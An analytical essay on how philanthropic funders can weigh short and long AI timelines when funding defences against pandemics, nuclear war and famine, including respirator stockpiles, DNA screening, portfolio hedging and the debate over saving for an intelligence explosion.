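Suppose two defences cost the same. The quick one is ready in 2028 and removes one unit of risk a year, while the slow one is ready in 2035 and removes three. If AI arrives in 2035, the quick defence will have removed 7 units and the slow one none. If AI arrives in 2050, the quick defence will have removed 22 units and the slow one 45. If these are the only two possible dates, the slow defence removes more risk on average when the chance of 2050 is above about 23%.

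Denkenberger's advice is therefore right for slow projects that are only somewhat better than quick ones, but a 30% chance of late AI is enough to justify a slow project that is three times as good. This calculation assumes that risk is constant over time. If Forethought is right that pandemics and great-power war may be especially likely just before superintelligence, protection in the last few years before AI arrives matters more, which favours any defence that is ready by then.

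### Whether there is something to defend against on both timelines

These defences are worth having on both timelines only if other dangers remain when AI advances quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the LEAP panel's mid-2026 forecasts for catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI can match the best humans at nearly everything by 2030, the median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 2% and attributes about 30% of the total risk to AI.

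Both sets of figures leave roughly five percentage points of risk unrelated to AI. The calculation is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people. It may also understate the value of pandemic defences if AI advances quickly, since some experts thought AI would play a part in nearly every catastrophe. Masks would protect people from a pathogen made with AI's help, however that risk is classified.

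AI also changes which defences are scarce. In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, Conrad (2026) advises funders to work on the obstacles that would remain if AI made science much faster. Conrad, who funds alternatives to meat, expects that regulation might then hold back cultivated meat more than laboratory research does. The advice is for causes other than catastrophic risk, but it seems to apply to pandemics too. AI may soon design vaccines very quickly, but somebody still has to test and manufacture them, and keep hospitals open in the meantime.

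### Reusable respirators

An elastomeric respirator is a rubber-like mask with replaceable filters. *The Four Pillars*, a proposal for defending against engineered pathogens, says that most of these masks let through less than a hundredth of the particles in the air. If an infected person and a healthy person both wear masks this good, and the masks also filter exhaled air, the healthy person's exposure falls about 10,000-fold. The masks work even if nobody has identified the pathogen.

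A reusable respirator costs about $20–80 and can work in clean air for six months without new filters. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection* (2024) describes a meeting on how these respirators could protect workers better than disposable masks and cost less over their lifetime. But according to the center's *Reusable respirators are needed in the Strategic National Stockpile* (2025), the great majority of masks in the American national stockpile are disposable and foreign-made. Manufacturers can take months to increase supplies in an emergency.

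*The Four Pillars* cites estimates that 12 to 45 million Americans would have to keep working outside their homes to keep infrastructure from collapsing. It suggests that the United States could stockpile 30 million reusable masks by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million. That is under $17 a mask, less than the usual price today, so the plan relies on a large discount. At $40 each, the masks would cost $1.2 billion. The government bought about 2.7 million masks in 2023 and 2024.

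The date also looks optimistic if governments have to pay, because BlueDot's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* allows two to three years for a campaign to persuade a single government. Hornbeck (2026) reports in *UK Health Security Agency to expand PPE stockpile* that Britain is already expanding its stocks of protective equipment as part of a £1 billion preparedness plan. Governments could also keep respirators closer to the people who need them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* proposes that federal agencies, and organisations that receive federal money for disaster preparedness, should have at least one respirator for each critical employee.

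Upkeep is the main weakness. *The Four Pillars* says the masks can last more than ten years in storage, but that the usual recommendation is to replace them after about five, which would double the yearly cost. ASPR (2026), the US agency responsible for the national stockpile, admits that its stockpile budget has not kept pace with requirements and that it must also replace expired supplies. People also need to wear the masks properly and have clean places to eat and sleep.

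Today's AI makes the masks more valuable. Williams (2026), in *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make*, reports on a warning to Congress that AI is making bioweapons easier to produce. An attacker might use AI to design a pathogen that defeats existing vaccines, but designing one that gets through a good filter would be much harder.

### DNA synthesis screening

Companies that sell custom-made DNA to laboratories can screen each order by checking who the customer is and whether any sequences are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. As Clatterbuck argued in *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless*, such controls on materials matter more when AI supplies the knowledge that attackers used to lack.

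The White House issued a new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The policy also covers benchtop machines that make DNA, which will have to block any job that approved screening software has not cleared. A federal standards agency will test the software, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

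The policy takes full effect in October 2027, soon enough to help even if transformative AI arrives in 2029. But it does not cover privately funded buyers, and a future president could change it. Two bills in Congress could extend screening to the whole American market. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies may adopt screening anyway to keep access to American customers. Suppliers bear much of the cost of screening, so companies that screen risk losing business to those that don't until the rules apply to all of them.

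In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) describe the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They warn that AI agents and new laboratory methods may make many current checks inadequate, and say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being effective. As far as they know, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

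Screening may therefore be worth more if AI comes early than if it comes late. It can make an attack harder for the next few years, but by 2045 people may have found many ways around today's checks. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* calls screening a stopgap until the government has a more comprehensive system. Some of the work would still be useful later, since Monrad and colleagues expect the standards and customer checks to help with other risky technologies.

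### Early warning by sequencing

Most tests detect a particular germ, but metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage or a nasal swab, so it can reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. This would be especially useful against a pathogen that spreads for months before making people seriously ill.

*The Four Pillars* sets a goal of detecting any new pathogen at least a month before it has infected most of the world. If infections double every three days, they grow from 0.1% of the population to just over half in nine doublings, or 27 days, so the system must detect the pathogen by the time it has infected about 0.1% of people. If infections double every ten days, detection at that point gives three months' warning. *The Four Pillars* estimates that a robust system could be running by the end of 2027 for less than about $100 million a year. Pilot projects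 have begun, but running them everywhere would be much harder.

A month's warning is enough time to hand out masks from a stockpile but not to make new ones. Early warning and stockpiles are therefore worth more together than the sum of their separate values, so a funder that scores each project alone will underrate both.

Early warning systems also have to run continuously, even in quiet years. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats Covid-19 as a stress test that exposed failures in American monitoring, and calls for systems that are always ready. Such work is easy to cut, but as the end of PREDICT showed, nobody can go back and collect the samples that were missed. Officials also have to believe a warning for it to be useful.

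Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that people should give at least as much attention to how AI can improve biological defences as to how it threatens them. For example, AI can help with detection by searching large amounts of sequence data for anything unusual. *The Four Pillars* predicts that detection will favour defenders in the long run, since recognising a dangerous sequence should be easier than designing one. This seems plausible once the sequence is in the data, but AI can't recognise a pathogen that no sample contains, so funding for sample collection will still matter.

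### Far-ultraviolet light and air filtration

Conventional germicidal light can harm skin and eyes. Far-ultraviolet light (far-UVC) has a shorter wavelength, about 222 nanometres, which kills germs but does not penetrate living skin or eyes, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Far-UVC light can virtually eliminate airborne virus*. Far-UVC lamps can therefore clean the air while people are in the room.

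Far-UVC lamps cut airborne bacteria by 92% in a room-sized test, according to Physics World's *Far-UVC light zaps airborne pathogens in realistic conditions*. That was equivalent to changing the air 35 times an hour, compared with 5 to 20 times for other methods. When people release germs at a steady rate, the concentration is inversely proportional to how fast the room removes them. If ventilation already changes the air three times an hour, adding the equivalent of 35 more changes cuts the concentration to 3/38 of its previous level, or about 8%. An ordinary portable filter that adds six changes cuts it to a third.

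Cleaner air should prevent infections, but germicidal lamps don't protect people in rooms without them. Anderson, Lott and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of far-UVC on pathogen reduction in healthcare facility built environments*, reviewed studies in healthcare and found strong laboratory results but little evidence from real use. InSight+ (2026) reports that a randomised trial of germicidal ultraviolet appliances in homes for older people found a significant reduction in the cumulative incidence of respiratory infections. CMM's *Study Reports Mixed Results on Germicidal UV Light Effectiveness* (2025), apparently about the same trial, describes its success as limited. The appliances treat air that passes through them, so the trial may provide little evidence about far-UVC lamps that light a whole room.

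A far-UVC lamp works as soon as someone switches it on, but installing enough lamps to slow a pandemic could take a decade or more. A funder can start with trials, which would take a few years, cost far less than mass installation, and show whether installation is worthwhile. If AI arrived first, the funder could cancel the installation. Portable air filters are already on sale, so they would be a better purchase for anyone who expects AI by 2030.

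Today's AI strengthens the case for clean air, because filters and lamps work against pathogens that nobody has identified. AI might also help engineers design cheaper lamps, but people would still have to install them in millions of buildings.

### Crisis communication between nuclear powers

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments opened a direct line about ten months after the crisis ended. Such a line costs very little compared with a weapons programme, and it lets leaders explain an accident or false alarm before the other side retaliates.

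A crisis hotline between governments works only if somebody answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary. Governments can install the equipment within months, but officials may need years to build the habit of using it, and they can lose that habit quickly when relations deteriorate.

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord argues that if the United States came close to AI that could neutralise China's nuclear weapons, China would have a strong incentive to strike first. A phone line could help if China had overestimated American progress. If China were right, the line would help much less, and the two countries would need an agreement about the AI itself. Countries could also use crisis channels to warn each other about AI accidents, such as a military system acting without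 orders.

Arsenal reductions would remove more of the danger but usually take much longer. Ord recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union eventually found a way to prove they were destroying bombers, by sawing them in half where the other side could see them from above. He thinks people come up with such ideas only after working on a problem for a long time. Funding work on reductions makes sense if transformative AI is decades away, but it could rarely produce a treaty before 2030.

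### Food without sunlight

After a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could cause more than five billion deaths from famine. Other scientists expect much less smoke to reach the upper atmosphere. A huge volcanic eruption could have a similar effect, so emergency food could be needed even if those scientists are right.

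Stockpiling a year of grain for eight billion people, at 600 grams a day each and $250 a tonne, would cost about $440 billion before storage, and buying it quickly would raise prices for the poor. The alternative, resilient food production, means preparing to grow or make food in the dark and cold. Farmers could switch to hardier crops, factories could turn wood or natural gas into food, and coastal countries could farm seaweed. Florian Jehn and colleagues calculated in 2024 that seaweed could supply the equivalent of 45% of human food demand within 9 to 14 months, though much of it would have to feed animals or replace other fuels because people can eat only limited amounts of seaweed.

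Plans and pilot factories would cost far less than storing a year of grain, and some could be ready within a few years. But nobody has tried anything like the full expansion, and it would depend on trade, energy and working governments, which a nuclear war might destroy.

Current AI can help model harvests and adapt plans to each country. But data centres and power supplies might not work after a war, so officials would need plans they could use without them. If full-scale nuclear war has about a 5% chance per century, as Ord estimates, a plan has about a 0.1% chance of being needed within two years and about a 1% chance within twenty. Most of the value therefore comes from scenarios where AI arrives late, unless competition over AI makes war much more likely in the next few years.

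### Refuges

A refuge is a place where some people could survive a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone outside. Finland and Switzerland have shelters for their whole populations, which also protect against biological and chemical threats. According to *The Four Pillars*, these cover only about 0.2% of humanity. They would save a small share of lives but might prevent extinction, so refuges look much better to a funder who counts only permanent losses.

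A particular concern in *The Four Pillars* is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. They might infect people, animals and plants and persist in soil and dust, so avoiding infected people would not be enough. The paper proposes a guidebook or AI assistant that would help ordinary groups seal a building and filter its air within two weeks, cutting contamination by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. Its guess is that the work would cost $5–10 million a year and could finish by the end of 2027, if the goal is possible at all.

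This is cheap to test, but people in a clean building would still have to go out for food, power and water, which is another reason to stockpile good respirators. Purpose-built refuges with years of supplies would take longer to build. Neither kind of refuge would give much protection against a hostile AI that could search for survivors, so they add little where AI takeover is the main danger.

### Projects for both timelines and projects for late worlds

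The table applies the screen to each project. The ratings are rough judgements, and "early" means that transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s.

| Project | Likely time to first effect | Value if AI comes early | Value if AI comes late | Can the funder adjust it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respirator stockpile | 1–3 years | High | High, with replacements | Buy faster or stop buying |
| DNA screening | About 1 year | High | Uncertain | Update or phase out |
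| Early warning | 1–3 years | High | High | Expand, but gaps are permanent |
| Wide far-UVC installation | 10 years or more | Low | High, if trials succeed | Start with trials |
| Crisis communication | Months to years | High | High | Hard to rush trust |
| Resilient food | 2–5 years | Moderate | High | Expand from pilot projects |
| Purpose-built refuges | 5 years or more | Low | Moderate | Start with a guidebook |

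Respirators, early warning and crisis communication are worthwhile whether AI comes early or late. They can be useful within about three years, and AI makes the dangers they address more urgent. DNA screening is worthwhile if AI comes early, but it belongs in a plan for 2045 only if people keep improving it. If AI comes early, spending on AI safety could still do more good per dollar than any of these four.

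For someone who expects AI soon, arsenal reductions, purpose-built refuges and widespread far-UVC installation are true hedges, because nearly all their value depends on AI arriving late. Resilient food production is mostly a hedge too, though early pilot projects could help in a war before 2030. If a funder's probability of late AI rises from 20% to 40%, the budgets for these projects should grow most, while the case for a basic mask stockpile would hardly change.

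## How funders divide and invest their money now

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder in the effective altruism community. Its grants for AI and biosecurity are both growing very quickly, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

| Year | AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity | Biosecurity relative to AI |
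|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168m | $30m | 18% |
| 2025 | $351m | $65m | 19% |
| 2026 | Over $1bn expected | Over $150m so far | About 15% so far |

The last row compares biosecurity grants through about the end of August with forecast AI grants for the whole year. If biosecurity grants continue at the same pace, their total for the year should be slightly over a fifth of the AI total.

These ratios are near the bottom of an earlier range. A 2025 analysis of grants found that funding for non-AI extinction risks equaled 16% of AI safety funding in 2024, but averaged up to 50% over 2022–2024. Since that average includes 2024, the ratio must have been above 50% in 2022, 2023 or both. Non-AI work therefore seems to have lost most of its relative share before 2025, and the ratio has changed little since. In dollars, biosecurity grants have grown fivefold in two years. At least for this funder and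 this risk, that growth seems to conflict with the impression a reader shared with Rethink Priorities that funding for non-AI existential risks had fallen dramatically.

The ratio of biosecurity funding to AI risk funding depends on how grants are categorized. By Open Philanthropy's own labels, biosecurity received 4.0% of its 2024 grants and AI risk 18.4%, a ratio of 22%. Another 15.7% went to building the field of catastrophic risk in general, and roughly half of those grants were for AI safety. Counting half of that money as AI risk funding lowers the ratio to about 15%.

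Some funding is still labelled for catastrophic risks in general, but the label is a poor guide to spending on dangers other than AI and biological threats. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes a fund that has given over $400 million in more than 250 grants for academic research, career support and field-building. The fund covers work outside the foundation's AI and biosecurity funds, but it also focuses mainly on AI and bioengineering. The foundation has no separate fund for nuclear war. The consortium that replaced some of the MacArthur Foundation's nuclear money spends about $5 million a year, a thirtieth of what Coefficient Giving has given to biosecurity so far this year. Longview, which also supports nuclear work, directed over $50 million in 2025 to more than 50 projects on catastrophic risks of all kinds.

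### Whether the biosecurity grants are a hedge

A funder could give a sixth of its money to biosecurity as a hedge against late AI, or because it expects AI to make pandemics more likely very soon. Coefficient Giving's reasons are closer to the second. In its call for biosecurity proposals this spring, it named mirror bacteria and viruses engineered with AI tools as possible sources of the biggest risks to humanity, and warned that AI could make new biological weapons easier to obtain. *The Four Pillars*, the defence plan associated with its biosecurity team, aims to have mask stockpiles and early warning in place by the end of 2027. Even a funder who was sure that transformative AI would arrive in 2032 could have reason to support nearly all of this work.

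The work would still be useful if AI came late, so funding it partly protects the foundation against that possibility, whatever its motive. But we can infer little from the grants about how likely it thinks late AI is. The split may not reflect a judgement about the best use of money, because Coefficient Giving says that a lack of staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more. A field might get much more money just because it has two more experienced grantmakers.

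When the foundation talks about hedging, it means hedging within AI work. Claire Zabel leads a team that plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while the other AI teams spread their work across timelines. The head of AI and biosecurity grants, who now expects transformative AI sooner than before, thinks most of the foundation's work is worth doing even if timelines are long.

Coefficient Giving generally tries to make the last dollar do roughly as much good in each fund, and moves money if one fund offers clearly better returns, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Alexander Berger, the chief executive, adds that the foundation still has to make some tradeoffs between worldviews and between funds. These are easier now because nearly every fund has a larger budget this year.

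Budgets can also change faster than a funder expects. In March Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. By the end of August the foundation was on course to almost triple it, and had committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in the whole of 2025. Biosecurity funding also grew because the total budget grew. We will learn more about the foundation's commitment to non-AI work if the total budget falls while AI still looks urgent. About four fifths of its 2025 money came from a single partner, Good Ventures, so a change in that donor's finances could cause such a fall.

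### What leaders in the field expect

In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in existential-risk work shared their answers to a survey. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual ones. The median respondent gave a 25% chance of this by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. No respondent put the 50% date later than 2045.

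We can estimate the probability of late arrival by drawing a lognormal curve through the two medians, which leaves about 20% for the years after 2040. This estimate is rough, partly because fewer people answered the question about 2030, but it suggests that even a group with fairly short timelines should take late arrival seriously.

The survey also asked where the community should put more or less effort, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Preventing people from using AI to seize power had the most support, at +0.78. Work on making the future good, beyond ensuring that humanity survives, scored +0.51. Misaligned AI scored −0.14 overall. Respondents whose even-odds date was 2032 or earlier leaned towards more work on misalignment, while those with later dates leaned clearly towards less.

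People with longer timelines want a different portfolio, but the survey gives little evidence that they want to move money to work on pandemics or nuclear war. The most popular fields for extra resources were advocacy, policy and US-China relations. One respondent thought national-security agencies would probably deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism, so the community could focus on it less. Another saw biosecurity and nuclear security as ways to prevent an AI takeover.

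The sample is quite biased. People who expect AI to take many decades are less likely to become leaders in AI safety, and the organisers invited people from a fairly close-knit part of the field. One critic guessed that this part represents about 30% of thinking on the subject. The question about effort was also ambiguous. Some respondents may have wanted effort to grow in every field, while others assumed a fixed total, so that more for one field meant less for another.

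### 80,000 Hours' bet on early AI

The community divides people's work between causes as well as money. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours announced that it would do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. It kept its old articles online and its job board open to other causes, though with a higher bar. It would still cover biosecurity where AI makes the danger worse. Its managers admitted that they were "taking a bet" and that other fields would become more neglected. They suggested that somebody else might start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security.

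The organisation has since lengthened its stated timeline without changing the strategy. The announcement originally referred to artificial general intelligence by 2030. In early 2026 the organisation changed this to "within the next decade". It explained that it now thinks arrival is more likely between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, but that neither is more than 50% likely.

This is defensible. A shift of a few years probably does not change which careers are best, and 80,000 Hours had said from the start that it would need fairly strong reasons to change course. It can also specialise, as long as others cover the remaining causes. But a biosecurity funder can double its grants in a year, whereas a student who chooses another career today will not be an experienced biosecurity researcher in 2036. This seems to be the current allocation most exposed to a mistaken timeline.

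### Investing for the worlds where money matters most

Mission hedging means holding assets that gain value in situations where a donor's money is most needed. For example, a donor who fights climate change might buy oil shares, because there will probably be more damage to prevent if oil companies do well. Similarly, a donor who works on AI risk might buy shares in AI companies, which should rise if AI advances quickly, just as safety work becomes urgent.

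For a donor who works on non-AI risks, however, the same AI shares lose value if AI stalls, which is when humanity will have to live with nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics for longest. In an invented example, two funders each have $100 million and plan to spend a fifth of whatever it becomes on non-AI risks. One invests mostly in AI companies and the other in a wide mixture of assets.

| | AI-heavy endowment | Diversified endowment |
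|---|---|---|
| Worth if transformative AI comes before 2040 (70%) | $250m | $150m |
| Worth if it comes later or never (30%) | $40m | $120m |
| Expected worth | $187m | $141m |
| Non-AI budget if AI comes before 2040 | $50m | $30m |
| Non-AI budget if it comes later or never | $8m | $24m |

The AI-heavy endowment is worth a third more on average than the diversified one, but has only a third as much for non-AI work if AI comes late. Which is better for the non-AI budget depends on how quickly the returns to spending diminish. With constant returns, diversifying is better only if non-AI work does less than about 34% as much good when AI comes early as when it comes late. With logarithmic returns, that threshold rises to about 92%. Diversifying therefore looks better for most non-AI work if returns diminish in the usual way.

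A funder could invest its budgets separately, leaving $80 million in AI companies for AI work and putting the $20 million for other risks in diversified assets. If AI arrived late, the non-AI budget would then be $24 million instead of $8 million. The expected value of the whole endowment would fall only from $187 million to about $178 million. This hedge is cheap, but it works only if the managers don't later spend the diversified fund on AI projects.

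Concentrated holdings have another cost. An investment that falls by half has to double to recover, so large swings reduce its growth over time. Roughly,

compound growth = average yearly return − (standard deviation)² / 2

If the market returns 6.1% in an average year with a standard deviation of 15%, it compounds at about 5% a year. AI shares with the same average return and twice the standard deviation would compound at about 1.6%. Over ten years, $100 million would typically become about $163 million in the market but only about $117 million in AI shares. A donor should accept this slower growth only if AI shares have higher average returns than investors expect, or if money is worth much more when AI shares do well.

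Such wealth can also shrink quickly. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). Yet Lifland and colleagues, among others, shortened their AI timelines that November. AI shares depend on profits, interest rates and politics as well as technical progress, so they can fall while transformative AI is getting closer. This makes them an unreliable hedge for AI safety donors. If governments halted AI development because it had become too dangerous, safety work might be more urgent than ever and the shares nearly worthless.

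A funder of non-AI work could go further and bet against AI shares, using options that pay out if prices collapse. But options expire, and nobody knows when a stall would become obvious, so the funder might have to keep buying new ones for a decade. Owning fewer AI shares is simpler, though it still takes some effort because ordinary index funds now hold a lot of them.

### Donors whose wealth depends on AI companies

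Much of the money that may soon reach existential-risk work will come from the AI industry. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and donors connected with Anthropic have perhaps $400 billion in philanthropic assets. If they spent 10% a year, they would give away $40 billion annually, about five times what the Gates Foundation gives. Berger stresses that the estimate depends on the value of two potentially volatile companies.

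The rate of spending is just as uncertain. Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who took part in the same discussion, says past generations of wealthy people have tended to give 1–1.5% a year. At that rate, $400 billion would yield only $4–6 billion a year. Reich also worries that donors will leave their money in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that provide an immediate tax benefit and set no deadline for giving. Berger's impression is that these funds pay out around 20% a year on average, but Reich replies that some accounts could still sit untouched for decades.

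If both companies lost a quarter of their value, the $400 billion would shrink by $100 billion. At a 10% spending rate, charities would receive $10 billion less a year, about eight times what Coefficient Giving is likely to spend on AI and biosecurity together this year. The loss would also affect many donors at once, as FTX's collapse did on a smaller scale.

Other donors to non-AI work will therefore probably have more money in early worlds than in late ones. If AI booms, even 1% of $40 billion would provide $400 million a year for pandemics and nuclear security. If it stalls, those fields may have to rely on the few funders whose wealth does not depend on AI. Because returns diminish, a dollar saved for a late world would then do more good than an estimate based on today's funding suggests.

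Berger concludes that donors who can spend now should probably spend faster. Small, urgent gaps may disappear once the new money arrives, and organisations need time to prepare for it. Asterisk receives money from Coefficient Giving, and organisations like Berger's would benefit if new donors gave through them. But the argument applies to anyone with cash to give.

### Whether to save for an intelligence explosion

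MacAskill recommends nearly the opposite for large donors who take transformative AI seriously. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast episode with his colleague Tom Davidson, he argues that philanthropists should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves AI, rather than before it. He thinks investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold because markets have not priced in transformative AI. Charities could also expand much faster by then, because they could use AI workers instead of staff who take months to hire. Large institutions would be slow to adapt, so donors who move quickly might find exceptionally cost-effective opportunities.

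MacAskill would still fund the best opportunities available now, perhaps with hundreds of millions of dollars a year across the field. He thinks the best use of money will often be to prepare donors to give well later. He considers the case for waiting much weaker for small donors. He and Davidson also discuss the risk that a donor's values will change during a long wait, which the donor could reduce by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation. MacAskill mainly worries that giving well on a large scale may require years of practical experience that no amount of AI labour can speed up.

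Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* responds to a Forethought draft in which MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give 5% of their budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, which runs a platform for funding charitable projects, thinks the figure should be 30–50%.

Its main argument is that other donors' money is already in AI companies and will grow just as fast. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion this year and supply half of all funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, the amount others are expected to give will also have grown tenfold, from $100 billion a year to $1 trillion, and the donor's $10 billion will be about 1% of the total. If impact is proportional to a donor's share of funding, waiting makes sense only if the later period is about fifty times as important. Manifund's figures are illustrative, and MacAskill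 might accept a fifty-fold difference for a true intelligence explosion, but high investment returns alone are not enough to justify waiting.

Manifund also argues that organisations need time to find out what works and earn trust, and that donors learn by giving. It thinks people should use their money while they still have power, because by the time AI runs the foundations, humans may already have lost influence. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected more harshly that by then everyone may be dead, or the most valuable chances to help may be gone. One commenter attributed part of the disagreement to MacAskill's view that futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value. Someone who mostly wants to improve those futures has more reason to wait than someone trying to prevent extinction.

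The two spending rates have very different consequences for non-AI work. Take a donor with $1 billion who gives a fifth of all grants to non-AI risks:

| Share given by the end of 2029 | Non-AI grants in total | Per year over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10m | $3.3m |
| 30% | $60m | $20m |
| 50% | $100m | $33m |

At 5%, the donor could not fund even one of the $5 million-a-year core teams described earlier, while at 30–50% the donor could fund four to six. But Manifund's rate would not guarantee funding for these teams, because the extra money could all go to AI or to elections, which Manifund itself gives as an example of how to spend a lot quickly.

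One advantage of saving is that the money is still there if AI is late. Using the returns from the endowment example, a donor who spent 5% of $1 billion and kept the rest in AI companies would then have $380 million left, compared with $240 million for one who spent 40%. If the first donor had held diversified assets instead, they would have $1.14 billion. So saving can be a good hedge against late AI, but MacAskill's case for it relies heavily on investments that would do badly if AI is late. Spending the money later also can't make up for the years in which a neglected field lost its people.

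MacAskill's plan suits some non-AI work better than other work. He suggests using AI researchers to speed up biodefence, which could be very effective for designing vaccines or searching for unusual sequences. But masks have to be stockpiled before an outbreak, and a commenter on Manifund's reply gave two similar examples from food security: growing crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. The commenter thought such work should come well before artificial general intelligence, because the risks of nuclear war and pandemics will rise sharply as it approaches. MacAskill's exception for spending that has to come early could cover all of this, but 5% of a budget would not fund much of it if the same money also had to pay for preparing the donor's AI grants.
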